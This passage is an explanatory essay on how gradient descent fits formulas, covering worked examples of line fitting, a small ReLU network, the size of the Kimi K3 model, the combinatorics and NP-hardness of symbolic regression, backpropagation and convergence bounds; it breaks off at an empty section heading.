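# How gradient descent searches spaces of formulas, and why the learned formula can be far larger than any written by people

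## Models as formulas, and how large they get

A machine-learning model is a formula that uses arithmetic to turn numerical inputs into an output. It also contains other numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts automatically until the formula's outputs agree with a collection of examples. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. The programs behind current chatbots are formulas of this kind, and the largest one whose parameters anyone can download has 2.8 trillion of them. No equation that people have written to describe the world comes anywhere near that size.

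### Fitting a line

The simplest case is much older than computers. Suppose a plant is 2 centimetres tall after one week, 3 after two weeks and 5 after three, and someone wants to predict its height from its age. A straight line has the formula

height = a + b·age

where age is the input, height is the output, and a and b are the parameters. Each choice of a and b gives a different line. The set of all these lines is the candidate space, meaning the set of formulas that the learning procedure could return.

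Choosing among them requires a measure of how badly a line fits, called the loss. A common choice is the average of the squared errors. The line 1 + age passes exactly through the first two points and misses the third by a centimetre, so its loss is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.33. The line 1/3 + 1.5·age passes through none of the points, but it misses them by only 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6 of a centimetre, so its loss is about 0.06, the lowest possible for a straight line. A short calculation gives the best a and b for a line, but no such calculation exists for most of the formulas that matter here, so the search has to go step by step.

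The three measurements are the training data. Test data are measurements that the procedure did not use, and the error on them is the test error. If the plant is 6 centimetres tall in week four, the best line's prediction of 6.33 has a squared error of about 0.11. A larger candidate space that allows a term in age² includes the curve 2 − 0.5·age + 0.5·age². This curve goes exactly through all three training points, so its loss is zero, but it predicts 8 centimetres for week four, a squared error of 4. Researchers keep some data back for testing because a formula with a lower training loss can predict new measurements much worse.

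### A neural network written out

Straight-line formulas cannot express some very simple rules. One such rule takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The straight-line formula for two inputs is a + b·x1 + c·x2. When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so a = 0. When only x1 is 1, the output must be 1, so b = 1, and by the same reasoning c = 1. But then the formula outputs 2 when both inputs are 1, and the rule requires 0, so no choice of a, b and c works.

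One extra ingredient is enough to repair this. Let relu(z) be the larger of z and 0, so that relu(3) is 3 and relu(−3) is 0. Then the formula

relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

computes the rule. With both inputs at 0 it gives 0 − 2·0 = 0, since relu(−1) is 0. With one input at 1 it gives 1 − 2·0 = 1. With both at 1 it gives 2 − 2·1 = 0.

This is a neural network, though a tiny one. The name comes from a loose analogy with nerve cells. Each relu with its contents is a unit, and units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. The general network of this shape is

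v1·relu(w11·x1 + w12·x2 + b1) + v2·relu(w21·x1 + w22·x2 + b2) + c

and it has nine parameters: four w's, two b's, two v's and c. The formula above is the case in which every w is 1, b1 is 0, b2 is −1, v1 is 1, v2 is −2 and c is 0. The candidate space consists of every possible setting of the nine numbers.

So a person chooses the shape, and training chooses the numbers. That division of labour holds for neural networks of any size. Bigger ones have more inputs, more units in each layer and more layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next, and they mix in some other standard functions besides relu. (Symbolic regression, the search for a short equation that fits data, leaves the shape open as well.)

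### Three ways to measure size

A formula's size can mean its number of parameters, the number of operations needed to compute its output, or the number of symbols needed to write it out in full. The choice of measure hardly matters for the nine-parameter network, which takes fourteen operations to compute (six multiplications, six additions and two relus) and fits on one line.

As a network grows, the length of its written formula increases much faster than its number of parameters or operations. A network with two inputs, three successive layers of 100 units each, and one output has 20,601 parameters and takes about 41,000 operations to compute. A computer calculates each unit's value once, stores it, and reuses it throughout the next layer. A written formula with no names for intermediate results must write them out in full each time they are used. Each unit in the second layer repeats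 all 100 expressions from the first, each unit in the third repeats 100 of those longer expressions, and the output combines 100 of the results. The full formula therefore contains a million copies of first-layer expressions. A fourth layer of 100 units would add 10,100 parameters and make the written formula about a hundred times longer.

The number of parameters in a formula can also be larger or smaller than the number of operations needed to compute it. A formula may use one parameter many times in a single calculation, or it may contain parameters that are not used for most inputs. The largest current models have a great many parameters of this second kind.

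### Equations people wrote

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as F = G·m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are their masses and r is the distance between them. The formula has three inputs and four operations. The constant G is the only number in it that had to be measured. Newton worked out the formula's structure by reasoning about the motions of the planets and the Moon.

Few subjects can be described by such simple formulas, and economics is an example of how large a model people will write for one that can't. The Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed* traces the history from a 25-equation model of the US economy by Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger, which Irma and Frank Adelman programmed on an IBM computer in the 1950s, to FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main computer model since the mid-1990s. FRB/US has about 380 equations, which cover households, firms, inflation,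 interest rates, taxes and government spending, among other things.

Like a neural network, FRB/US contains fitted numbers. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider explain in *The FRB/US Model* (2014) that Fed economists set some of its parameters from outside evidence, such as the shares of income that go to labour and capital, and estimate others statistically. They estimate the equations in pieces because the model is too large to estimate all at once. The difference from a neural network is that the economists decided what each piece would represent before they fitted it. One group of households in the model, for instance, cannot borrow or draw on savings and spends its whole income every quarter.

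Because each part of the model has a known role, a user can replace one part and see how the results change. Brayton and colleagues simulated a one-percentage-point rise in the Fed's interest rate under two assumptions about how people form expectations. The output gap (the distance of actual output from its sustainable level) dropped by at most 0.4 percentage point when people in the model forecast from past patterns in the data, and by at most 0.1 when they forecast with full knowledge of how the model works. Economists argue about these assumptions, but it is clear which part of the model they are arguing about.

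### A formula with 2.8 trillion parameters

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the language model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its main inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, though it also accepts images. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each of roughly 160,000 tokens that might come next. In the main stage of training such a model, the loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Later stages adjust the same parameters by rewarding good answers.

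The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion, just under 4 per cent, for any one token. It uses only some of them because it has a design called a mixture of experts. Most layers contain 896 blocks, called "experts", and a small part of the formula computes scores that determine which 16 to use for each token.

The dimensions on Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, show where the trillions of parameters come from. If each expert follows the usual design for its type, it consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to about 2.7 trillion. The shape of the formula fits in a short table that people wrote, but all the model's parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Each parameter in use requires roughly one multiplication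 and one addition, so processing a token takes about 200 billion operations, plus some work that grows with the length of the text.

Comparing K3 with FRB/US is crude, because K3's size is counted in parameters and FRB/US's in equations, but the gap is so large that precision hardly matters. Even if every FRB/US equation had 100 coefficients, a generous estimate, the model would have 38,000, and K3 would still have over 70 million times as many parameters. Reading K3's parameters would teach a person very little about the model, and at one per second it would take about 89,000 years.

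In October 2026 Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 that is no larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing power used in the later stages of training. A China News Service report, 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, gave its size as on the order of 3 trillion parameters and ranked it as the largest open model in the world, where "open" means that anyone may download the parameters. The 3 trillion is rounded from the 2.8 trillion listed on the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Other recent open models are smaller. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion in use per token, according to NVIDIA, and the French company Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. No larger open model appears to have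 come out by early December 2026.

It is not known whether K3 is the largest learned formula. The leading developers of closed models keep their parameters private and mostly do not publish the parameter count either. xAI is a partial exception. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported the company's figure of 1.5 trillion for a model named Grok V9-Medium. K3's own report says that K3 performs worse overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither company has said how large those models are. They could be larger than K3, but better training could also explain the difference.

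### Large programs are also large

People also build things on a comparable scale by hand. Large software projects run to many millions of lines. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions, and no single person has read them all. A program, like a formula, is a recipe for turning inputs into outputs, so it is fair to compare their lengths. Counting programs makes the difference in length between learned formulas and those written by people much smaller.

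The difference is in how the parts got there. Thousands of programmers wrote the kernel, each adding pieces for a purpose, and they gave those pieces names, comments and a recorded history of changes. An engineer who wants to know how the kernel reads a file from a disk can look up the code that does it and ignore nearly all the rest. Much of the code is obscure, and documentation is often out of date or missing, but whoever wrote each line had a reason for it and could usually have explained it.

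Each parameter in K3 has a location, such as a row and column in one table of one expert in one layer, and a value. Training set that value by adjusting all the parameters together to reduce the loss. Nobody decided what the number was for, and it may have no separate purpose that anyone could state. K3's parameters are as public as FRB/US's coefficients, but no manual explains what each one does. The code that defines K3's shape is ordinary software with named parts. It would run just as well with random numbers in the tables, but it would produce nonsense, because everything that makes the output useful is in the values. This raises the questions of how training can find good values for 2.8 trillion parameters when it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and what anyone can know about the resulting formula.

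## How the number of candidates grows with nonlinear terms

A straight-line formula with n inputs has n + 1 coefficients, one for each input and one constant. The count grows much faster if the formula can include products and powers of the inputs, like the age² term that let the plant curve bend. A product of inputs, such as x1·x2², is called a monomial. Its degree is the number of factors, counting repeats, so x1·x2² has degree 3. The constant term counts as a monomial of degree 0. A polynomial is a sum of monomials, each with its own coefficient.

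### Counting monomials

With two inputs there are six monomials of degree 2 or less: 1, x1, x2, x1², x1·x2 and x2². With more inputs or higher degrees, the list soon becomes too long to write out, but its length is easy to calculate.

Represent a monomial of degree at most k in n inputs as a row of k dots and n bars. The dots before the first bar give the power of x1, the dots between the first and second bars give the power of x2, and so on. Any dots after the last bar are left over, which allows for degrees below k. With two inputs and degree 2, the row •|•| stands for x1·x2, and the row |•|• stands for x2. Every monomial has exactly one row and every row gives one monomial, so the number of monomials is the number of ways to choose which k of the n + k places hold dots:

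C(n + k, k) = (n + k)! / (n!·k!)

Here n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Two inputs at degree 2 give C(4, 2) = 6, as in the list above. Ten inputs at degree 3 give C(13, 3) = (13·12·11)/(3·2·1) = 286.

| Inputs | Up to degree 1 | Up to degree 2 | Up to degree 3 | Up to degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 | 1,001 |
| 203 | 204 | 20,910 | 1,435,820 | 74,303,685 |

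When the number of inputs n is much larger than the degree k, the number of possible terms is roughly n^k/k!, so doubling the inputs at degree 3 multiplies it by about eight. In *Hadamard product in deep learning*, a survey of networks that multiply signals together, Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the growth with degree as exponential and impractical for data with many inputs. Their general formula has separate coefficients for x1·x2 and x2·x1, so 203 inputs at degree 3 give about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 1.4 million when duplicates are merged.

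The calculation that finds the best straight line also finds the best 286 coefficients, given enough examples, so no search is needed. This works because x1·x2² is a known number once the inputs are known, and the prediction is still a sum of coefficients times known numbers. The amount of arithmetic grows roughly as the cube of the number of coefficients.

### A wing with 203 inputs

*Data-informed lifting line theory* (Sharma, Actor and Bosler, 2026) provides an engineering example of this growth. Lifting-line theory, which Ludwig Prandtl published in 1918, is a quick way to estimate the lift and drag along a wing, but it becomes inaccurate for short or swept wings. Sharma and colleagues trained a neural network to correct the theory's estimates towards those of a slower, more accurate program. The network takes 203 inputs: 40 positions along the wing, four properties of the wing at each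 position, and three single numbers (the sweep, the ratio of length to width, and the angle at which the wing meets the air). Its 82 outputs are the lift and drag at each position and the total lift and drag.

They considered using a polynomial instead but rejected it solely because it would need too many coefficients. A degree-2 polynomial needs 20,910 coefficients for each output, or 1.7 million for all 82. A degree-3 polynomial needs 1,435,820 for each output, or about 118 million in all. Their networks have between 128,635 and 356,651 parameters for all 82 outputs together.

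Sharma and colleagues never fitted a polynomial, so the comparison is about size, not accuracy. It is more convincing for degree 3 than for degree 2. They call the calculation prohibitive with 400,000 examples, but at degree 2 a modern computer can solve for the 20,910 coefficients of each output, and most of the work has to be done only once for all 82 outputs. At degree 3, each output has more than three times as many coefficients as there are examples, so the examples cannot determine them.

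The count also depends on the choice of inputs. The training wings came from varying only six settings, such as sweep, twist and taper, so the 203 inputs change together in a few ways. If the inputs were the six settings, including the wing's cross-section coded as a number, a polynomial of degree 3 would need only C(9, 3) = 84 coefficients per output. However, it would work only for wings that those settings can describe, and the 203 inputs cover many other shapes.

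### Choosing which terms to keep

Someone who wants a short equation will keep only some of the 286 terms from the ten-input example. Each term can be included or left out, which gives 2^286 possible structures, or about 10^86. A computer that had tested a billion billion structures every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35 of them.

Limiting the number of terms helps, but only for very short formulas. There are about 15 billion ways to choose 5 terms from 286, and about 9 × 10^17 ways to choose 10. Each choice gives a family of formulas, because the coefficients can take any values.

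A simple formula can also become very long when written as a sum of monomials. Jiang, Nasim and Xue (2023), in *Vertical Symbolic Regression*, use the example (x1 + x2)(x3 + x4)(x5 + x6)... With ten brackets, this formula has 20 inputs and 19 operations. Multiplied out, it becomes a sum of 1,024 monomials, which a search would have to pick from the 30,045,015 monomials of degree 10 or less in 20 inputs. This is a good reason to search for formulas of any shape instead, although there are also a great many of those.

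### Counting formulas of any shape

An expression tree is a diagram of a formula, with operations at the branch points and inputs or constants at the tips. The tree for (x1 + x2)·x3 has the multiplication at the top, the addition and x3 below it, and x1 and x2 below the addition. Each operation, input or constant is a node, so this tree has five nodes.

Suppose that every operation combines two things, as addition and multiplication do. A tree with n operations then has n + 1 tips. The number of possible shapes is C(2n, n)/(n + 1), known as the nth Catalan number, which runs 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 as n goes from 1 to 5. With two operations, for example, the brackets can go around the first pair, as in (a + b) + c, or the second, as in a + (b + c). If there are p operations to choose from at each branching and L inputs or constants to choose from at each tip, the number of formulas with n operations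 is

C(2n, n)/(n + 1) · p^n · L^(n+1)

as Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, set out. Take the four operations of arithmetic, and let each tip be x1, x2 or an adjustable constant. There are 36 formulas with one operation, 864 with two, 25,920 with three and about 3 × 10^15 with ten.

The number of candidates grows exponentially with formula length because each extra operation multiplies it. There are four choices for the operation and three for the extra tip it adds, and the number of possible shapes grows by a factor that approaches 4. For long formulas, one more operation therefore gives nearly 4·3·4 = 48 times as many candidates.

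Functions of a single quantity, such as sine or the logarithm, add still more candidates. The top of a tree with n operations is either a one-input function, with n − 1 operations below it, or a two-input operation, with n − 1 operations divided between its two sides. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the total for any n. Lample and Charton, who trained a neural network to solve integrals, used 15 one-input functions, four two-input operations and 11 possible tips. These give 649 expressions with one operation, 66,847 with two and about 5 × 10^33 with fifteen, the largest size they used.

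Search programs often limit the depth of a tree, meaning the number of steps from its top to its furthest tip. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (Nomura, Hamano and Ono, 2026) gives an upper bound on the number of shapes that still grows exponentially under a depth limit of 10, by a factor of about 3.73 per node instead of 4.

Real equations can be long enough to have a very large number of candidates. AI Feynman, a standard test for formula-finding programs, has 120 equations, mostly from Richard Feynman's physics textbook. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest has 40 nodes. Keeping the shape of that equation's tree and changing only the node labels gives about 1.4 × 10^32 formulas, equivalent to between six and seven choices at every node. Letting the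 shape vary gives vastly more, but the program described in the paper still recovered all 120 equations from noise-free data.

### Trying every short formula

These counts treat x + a and a + x as different formulas, so they overstate the number of distinct functions. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) measured this overstatement for formulas with one input. They generated all 5.2 million trees with up to 10 nodes that could be built from six operations, the input x and adjustable constants. Many differed only in the order of a sum or added two constants where one would do, and others became identical once the constants were free to take their best values. Merging these duplicates left 134,234 functions, about one for every 39 trees.

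A computer can fit that many functions one by one, but not many more. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025), a review of the method, puts the typical limit at 10 nodes, which takes about 200 hours of processor time. Even much more computing power would add only about one node. A straight line needs five nodes, and Newton's law of gravitation needs eight if squaring counts as one operation.

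Within that limit, checking every formula can work better than other methods. Desmond describes a test on 100,000 points from the standard bell curve of statistics. The exhaustive search identified the curve with a seven-node formula. Of five other leading programs, one found it in an 11-node form and the other four returned only approximations. However, Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* that an exhaustive method searches all of a restricted space, while the usual evolutionary methods search part of a nearly complete one.

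### Why finding the best formula is NP-hard

A huge number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. The number of routes across a road network grows exponentially with the size of the network, yet a navigation app quickly finds the shortest one. There are infinitely many straight lines, yet a short calculation finds the one that best fits the data. To prove that a problem is hard, one must also rule out methods like these, which avoid checking every candidate. Jiang and colleagues write that symbolic regression is NP-hard because its search space is exponentially large, but the size of the space is not enough to show this.

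Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, though nobody has proved it. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to find a reduction, which is a fast way of translating a known NP-hard problem into the new one.

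Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, start from unbounded subset sum, which is like deciding whether stamps of given values, with as many of each as needed, can make up an exact amount of postage. Stamps worth 6, 10 and 15 pence can make 31 pence, since 6 + 10 + 15 = 31, but no combination of them makes 29 pence. The problem is NP-hard for arbitrary stamp values and targets.

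The reduction turns the stamps into a data set with a single example. The inputs are x1 = 6, x2 = 10 and x3 = 15, and the output is the target, 29. The only permitted operation is addition, and the only permitted tips are the inputs. Every formula is then a sum such as x1 + x1 + x3, or in general

m1·x1 + m2·x2 + m3·x3

where each m is a whole number, zero or more, that counts how often the input appears. A formula with zero error exists exactly when some combination of stamps is worth 29 pence. A fast method that always found the best formula would therefore solve every stamp problem: translate the stamps into data, find the best formula and check whether its error is zero. The translation itself only copies the numbers, so it takes hardly any time.

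Symbolic regression normally also allows adjustable constants. Virgolin and Pissis extend the proof to cover constants that are added, but not constants multiplied by an input, because addition is still the only operation. They add a second example in which all the inputs and the output are 0. A formula with a constant c outputs c on this example, so a perfect fit requires c to be 0, and the problem is the same as before.

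NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the common belief is right, no method can be fast on every data set and always return the best formula. Particular data sets may still be easy, including most of those that scientists collect. Even the stamp problem is easy when the numbers are small, since a computer can mark which totals from 1 to 29 are possible. The hard cases have many stamps whose values run to many digits, and a table of every total up to a 50-digit target would be impossibly large. Laboratory measurements with three or four reliable digits are very different from these cases.

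Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that the proof covers only sums of inputs, while real searches involve expressions such as sin(x1² + 2·x1³). The proof is still valid, because the general problem lets the user choose the permitted operations, including addition alone. But the objection does identify a limit, since the proof does not show that the search stays hard when multiplication, sines and adjustable coefficients are always available. The alternative proof from Song and colleagues does not settle this either, because they rewrite symbolic regression as a hard problem about trees in a graph. A reduction has to start from the hard problem and turn it into symbolic regression.

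### What real coefficients change

The example in the main proof becomes trivial if the multiplicities can be any real numbers. To solve

6·m1 + 10·m2 + 15·m3 = 29

set m1 = 29/6 and the other two to zero. The same division works for any list of stamps and any target, however many digits they have. The difficulty came entirely from requiring whole numbers, and the coefficients in an ordinary fitted formula are under no such restriction.

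A different difficulty remains when the formula has to be short. In 1995 B. K. Natarajan proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of terms that fits data to a given accuracy, even though the coefficients may be any real numbers. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of his proof that starts from a puzzle called exact cover. The puzzle is to decide, given a set of items and a list of triples of those items, whether some selection of the triples includes every item exactly once.

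In an exact cover puzzle, the goal is to choose triples that together contain each item exactly once. Suppose the items are the numbers 1 to 6 and the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. We can turn this into a fitting problem with one data example for each item and one candidate term for each triple. A term is 1 on the examples in its triple and 0 on the rest, and the target output is 1 on all six examples. Each term affects only three examples, so a perfect fit needs at least two terms. If it uses exactly two, their triples cannot overlap, because an overlap would leave some example with an output of 0. Each coefficient must therefore be 1, and the chosen triples must form an exact cover, which here is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. With m items, a perfect fit with m/3 terms exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, even if coefficients can be fractional or negative.

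Other ways of defining the search for a short formula are also NP-hard. Nguyen and colleagues recount a 1997 proof by Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda that this is true of finding the best fit with a fixed number of terms. A third approach adds a fixed penalty to the total squared error for every term used. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier proofs for this version did not apply, and supplied one that works for penalties between 0 and 3. They also cite a result that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a formula whose number of terms is within a factor of slightly less than ln n of the minimum, where n is the number of candidate terms.

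These results are also about the worst case. If the candidate terms are uncorrelated, meaning that the product of any two sums to zero over the examples, each term reduces the squared error by an amount that doesn't depend on which others are in the formula. The best ten terms are then the ten with the largest reductions. Measured quantities are usually correlated, so a term that reduces the error on its own may not reduce it any further once another term is in the formula.

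Anyone willing to keep all 286 terms avoids the choice and can calculate the best coefficients directly. A tiny change in a coefficient changes the loss by a tiny amount, but there is no such small step from a plus sign to a multiplication sign. This is why, as Desmond notes, gradient descent cannot work directly on the choice of operations.

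## How steepest descent moves through the space

Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a formula whose shape someone has already fixed. Each parameter has a slope, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay where they are. The list of all the slopes is the gradient, written ∇L, where L is the loss. If w stands for the whole list of parameters, one step of gradient descent is

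w ← w − η∇L

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old w. The Greek letter η (eta) is the step size, a small positive number that a person chooses. If the slope is positive, raising the parameter would raise the loss, so the minus sign makes the step lower the parameter.

### A curve with two parameters

Gradient descent can fit the formula y = w1·x + w2·x² to three data points (x, y), which are (1, 3), (2, 10) and (−1, 1). The loss here is half the mean squared error, because halving it simplifies the slopes. Both parameters start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. At the start, the formula predicts 0 everywhere, so its errors are −3, −10 and −1, and the loss is (9 + 100 + 1)/6, or about 18.33.

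The slope for each parameter is the average over the data of the error times the term that the parameter multiplies, which is x for w1 and x² for w2:

slope for w1 = (−3·1 − 10·2 − 1·(−1))/3 = −7.33

slope for w2 = (−3·1 − 10·4 − 1·1)/3 = −14.67

Multiplying the gradient by 0.1 and reversing the signs gives the new parameters, (0.733, 1.467). The loss falls from 18.33 to 1.30. A second step gives (0.929, 1.858) and a loss of 0.09. The parameters are approaching (1, 2), and the curve x + 2x² passes through all three points. From this start, each step reduces the remaining distance to 4/15 of what it was.

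### Step size and slow directions

Progress is much slower from (3, 1). That setting is as far from (1, 2) as (0, 0) is, but its loss is only 1.67, because w1 is too high and w2 is too low, and the two errors largely cancel in the predictions. The slopes are also small, so the first step only reaches (2.87, 1.07). Each step leaves 14/15 of the distance to (1, 2), so reducing that distance to a hundredth of its starting value takes 67 steps, compared with four from (0, 0).

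The loss forms a bowl over the plane of parameter values, steeper in some directions than in others. Its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 22/3 along the direction (1, 2) and 2/3 along the direction (2, −1). A step of gradient descent multiplies the error along a direction with curvature c by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the factor is 1 − 22/30 = 4/15 for the steep direction and 1 − 2/30 = 14/15 for the shallow one.

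A larger step size speeds up progress in the shallow direction, but above 3/11, or about 0.27, the error in the steep direction grows. At 0.3, for example, each step multiplies the steep error by −1.2, so it jumps across the bowl and lands further from the bottom than it started. The best compromise is 0.25, which leaves 5/6 of the error in both directions after each step and takes 26 steps to reduce it to a hundredth of its original size. At that setting, the steep part of the error changes sign at every step while the shallow part shrinks steadily, so the path zigzags down a narrow valley. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025), a thesis on training algorithms, describes this zigzag as the main weakness of plain gradient descent.

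Momentum, which Boris Polyak introduced in 1964, is a partial remedy. It adds a fraction of the previous step to each new step. Movements that keep changing sign then tend to cancel, and small movements in a consistent direction build up.

### All the slopes from one backward pass

The most obvious way to find a slope is to nudge one parameter, recalculate the loss and see how much the loss changed. This takes one extra evaluation of the loss for every parameter. It is also inexact, because the slope can change over the length of a large nudge, and the computer's rounding errors can distort the small change in loss from a tiny one.

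Backpropagation finds all the slopes exactly in a single pass. It uses the chain rule of calculus. If a rises three times as fast as b, and b rises twice as fast as c, then a rises six times as fast as c. For example, suppose a network has one unit, v·relu(w·x + b), where w = 1.5, b = −1 and v = 3, and there is one example with x = 2 and a target of 5. The value inside the relu is 2, the value after it is 2, and the output is 6, so the error is 1.

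The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the parameters:

- The slope of half the squared error with respect to the output is the error itself, 1.
- The output is v times 2, so the slope for v is 1·2 = 2.
- The output changes 3 times as fast as the relu's value, so the slope for that value is 1·3 = 3.
- The relu leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the slope for its contents, w·x + b, is also 3.
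- The contents change twice as fast as w and at the same rate as b, so the slope for w is 3·2 = 6 and the slope for b is 3.

The last two slopes are calculated using the same results from earlier steps. In a larger network, a unit's value may feed into many later units, and the backward pass adds up the contributions from all of them once before moving on to earlier units.

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, illustrates the saving with a product of many inputs. Multiplying 1,000 numbers takes 999 multiplications. The slope for each number is the product of all the others, so calculating the slopes separately takes 998 multiplications each, or nearly a million in total. The backward pass needs at most two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so the two passes together take fewer than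 3,000.

The same argument covers any formula built from simple operations. Each operation has only one or two inputs, and the backward pass does a small, fixed amount of work for each. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes at most a constant times the work of evaluating the loss once, however many parameters there are. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a version of this in 1983 with a constant of 3, though Gasnikov and colleagues point out that they counted only multiplications and divisions that involve no constants. *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020), which describes software for physicists, gives a limit of about 4 for a broader count of operations. Andreas Griewank developed the general theory, and the review *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces his "cheap gradient principle" to an observation by Philip Wolfe in 1982.

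For a model the size of Kimi K3, a backward pass is the only practical way to compute the slopes. K3's forward pass takes about 200 billion operations per token, and a neural network's backward pass takes about twice as many as its forward pass, so computing the loss and all its slopes takes roughly 600 billion. Nudging the 104 billion parameters in use one at a time would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, because each nudge requires another forward pass.

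The saving requires more memory, since the backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. Gasnikov and colleagues call this memory requirement the bottleneck in training large networks. Programmers often store only some of the values and recalculate the others when the backward pass reaches them.

Relu has no slope at zero, where its graph has a corner. Software picks a value there, usually 0, and this choice can give the wrong slope for a larger formula. For example, relu(t) − relu(−t) always equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the usual convention gives 0 at t = 0. Training rarely hits such a point exactly. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the bound on the computation needed for a gradient to formulas with corners.

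Curvature takes much more computation to calculate than slope. Newton's method uses curvature to rescale every direction, and would reach the bottom of the two-parameter bowl in one step from anywhere. But n parameters have n² second derivatives, which is about 8 × 10^24 for K3, and calculating them all by standard methods takes about n times as much computation as calculating the loss. This is the main reason large-scale training relies on slopes.

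### Why the number of parameters is not the obstacle

For losses that are convex and smooth, the number of steps does not grow in proportion to the number of candidates. If it did, being able to compute each gradient quickly would be little help. A loss is convex if, on the straight path between any two parameter settings, it never rises above the straight line joining the losses at the two ends. The two-parameter bowl is convex, and so is the squared error of any formula that is a sum of fixed terms times coefficients. A loss is smooth if there is a constant, conventionally also written L, such that moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. For the bowl, L is the largest curvature, 22/3.

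For a smooth convex loss and a step size of 1/L, the loss after k steps exceeds the minimum by at most

L‖w0 − w*‖²/(2k)

Here L is the smoothness constant, w0 is the starting point, w* is the best setting, and the double bars mean ordinary distance. For the bowl, starting from (0, 0), the limit is 18.33/k. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), a set of lecture notes, says that a step size of at most 1/L is convenient for the proof but larger steps can also converge. In the bowl, 1/L is 3/22, and any step size below twice that converges.

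The proof needs only smoothness and convexity. Because the loss is smooth, a step of size 1/L lowers it by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2L), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and every other L is the smoothness constant. Because the loss is convex, its current excess over the minimum is at most the sum of each slope times that parameter's difference from its best value. Together, these bounds imply that the excess after a step is at most L/2 times the amount by which the step reduced the squared distance to w*. These reductions together cannot exceed the initial squared distance, so the excesses over k steps add up to at most L‖w0 − w*‖²/2. The loss never rises, so the last excess is no larger than the average.

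The number of parameters, n, does not appear in the formula, but the bound can still depend on it indirectly. If every parameter has to move by 1, the squared distance is n, so the number of steps may grow in proportion to n. The computation per step also grows in proportion to n, so doubling the number of parameters might quadruple the work. By contrast, a grid search that tries ten values for each parameter has to check 10^n combinations, so adding a single parameter multiplies the work by ten. For the 20,601-parameter network described earlier, the number of combinations has 20,602 digits.

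Uneven curvature slows gradient descent. If the curvature ranges from μ to L, gradient descent with a step size of 1/L leaves at most a fraction 1 − μ/L of the distance to the minimum at each step, according to *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023). For the bowl, this fraction is 10/11. A formula with a billion parameters and nearly equal curvatures is easier to fit than one with two parameters whose curvatures differ by a factor of a million. Better methods slow down less. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a form of momentum that Nesterov published in 1983. Its worst-case excess after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k² instead of 1/k, and no method that uses only gradients can guarantee a faster rate for large problems of this kind.

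### What neural networks lose

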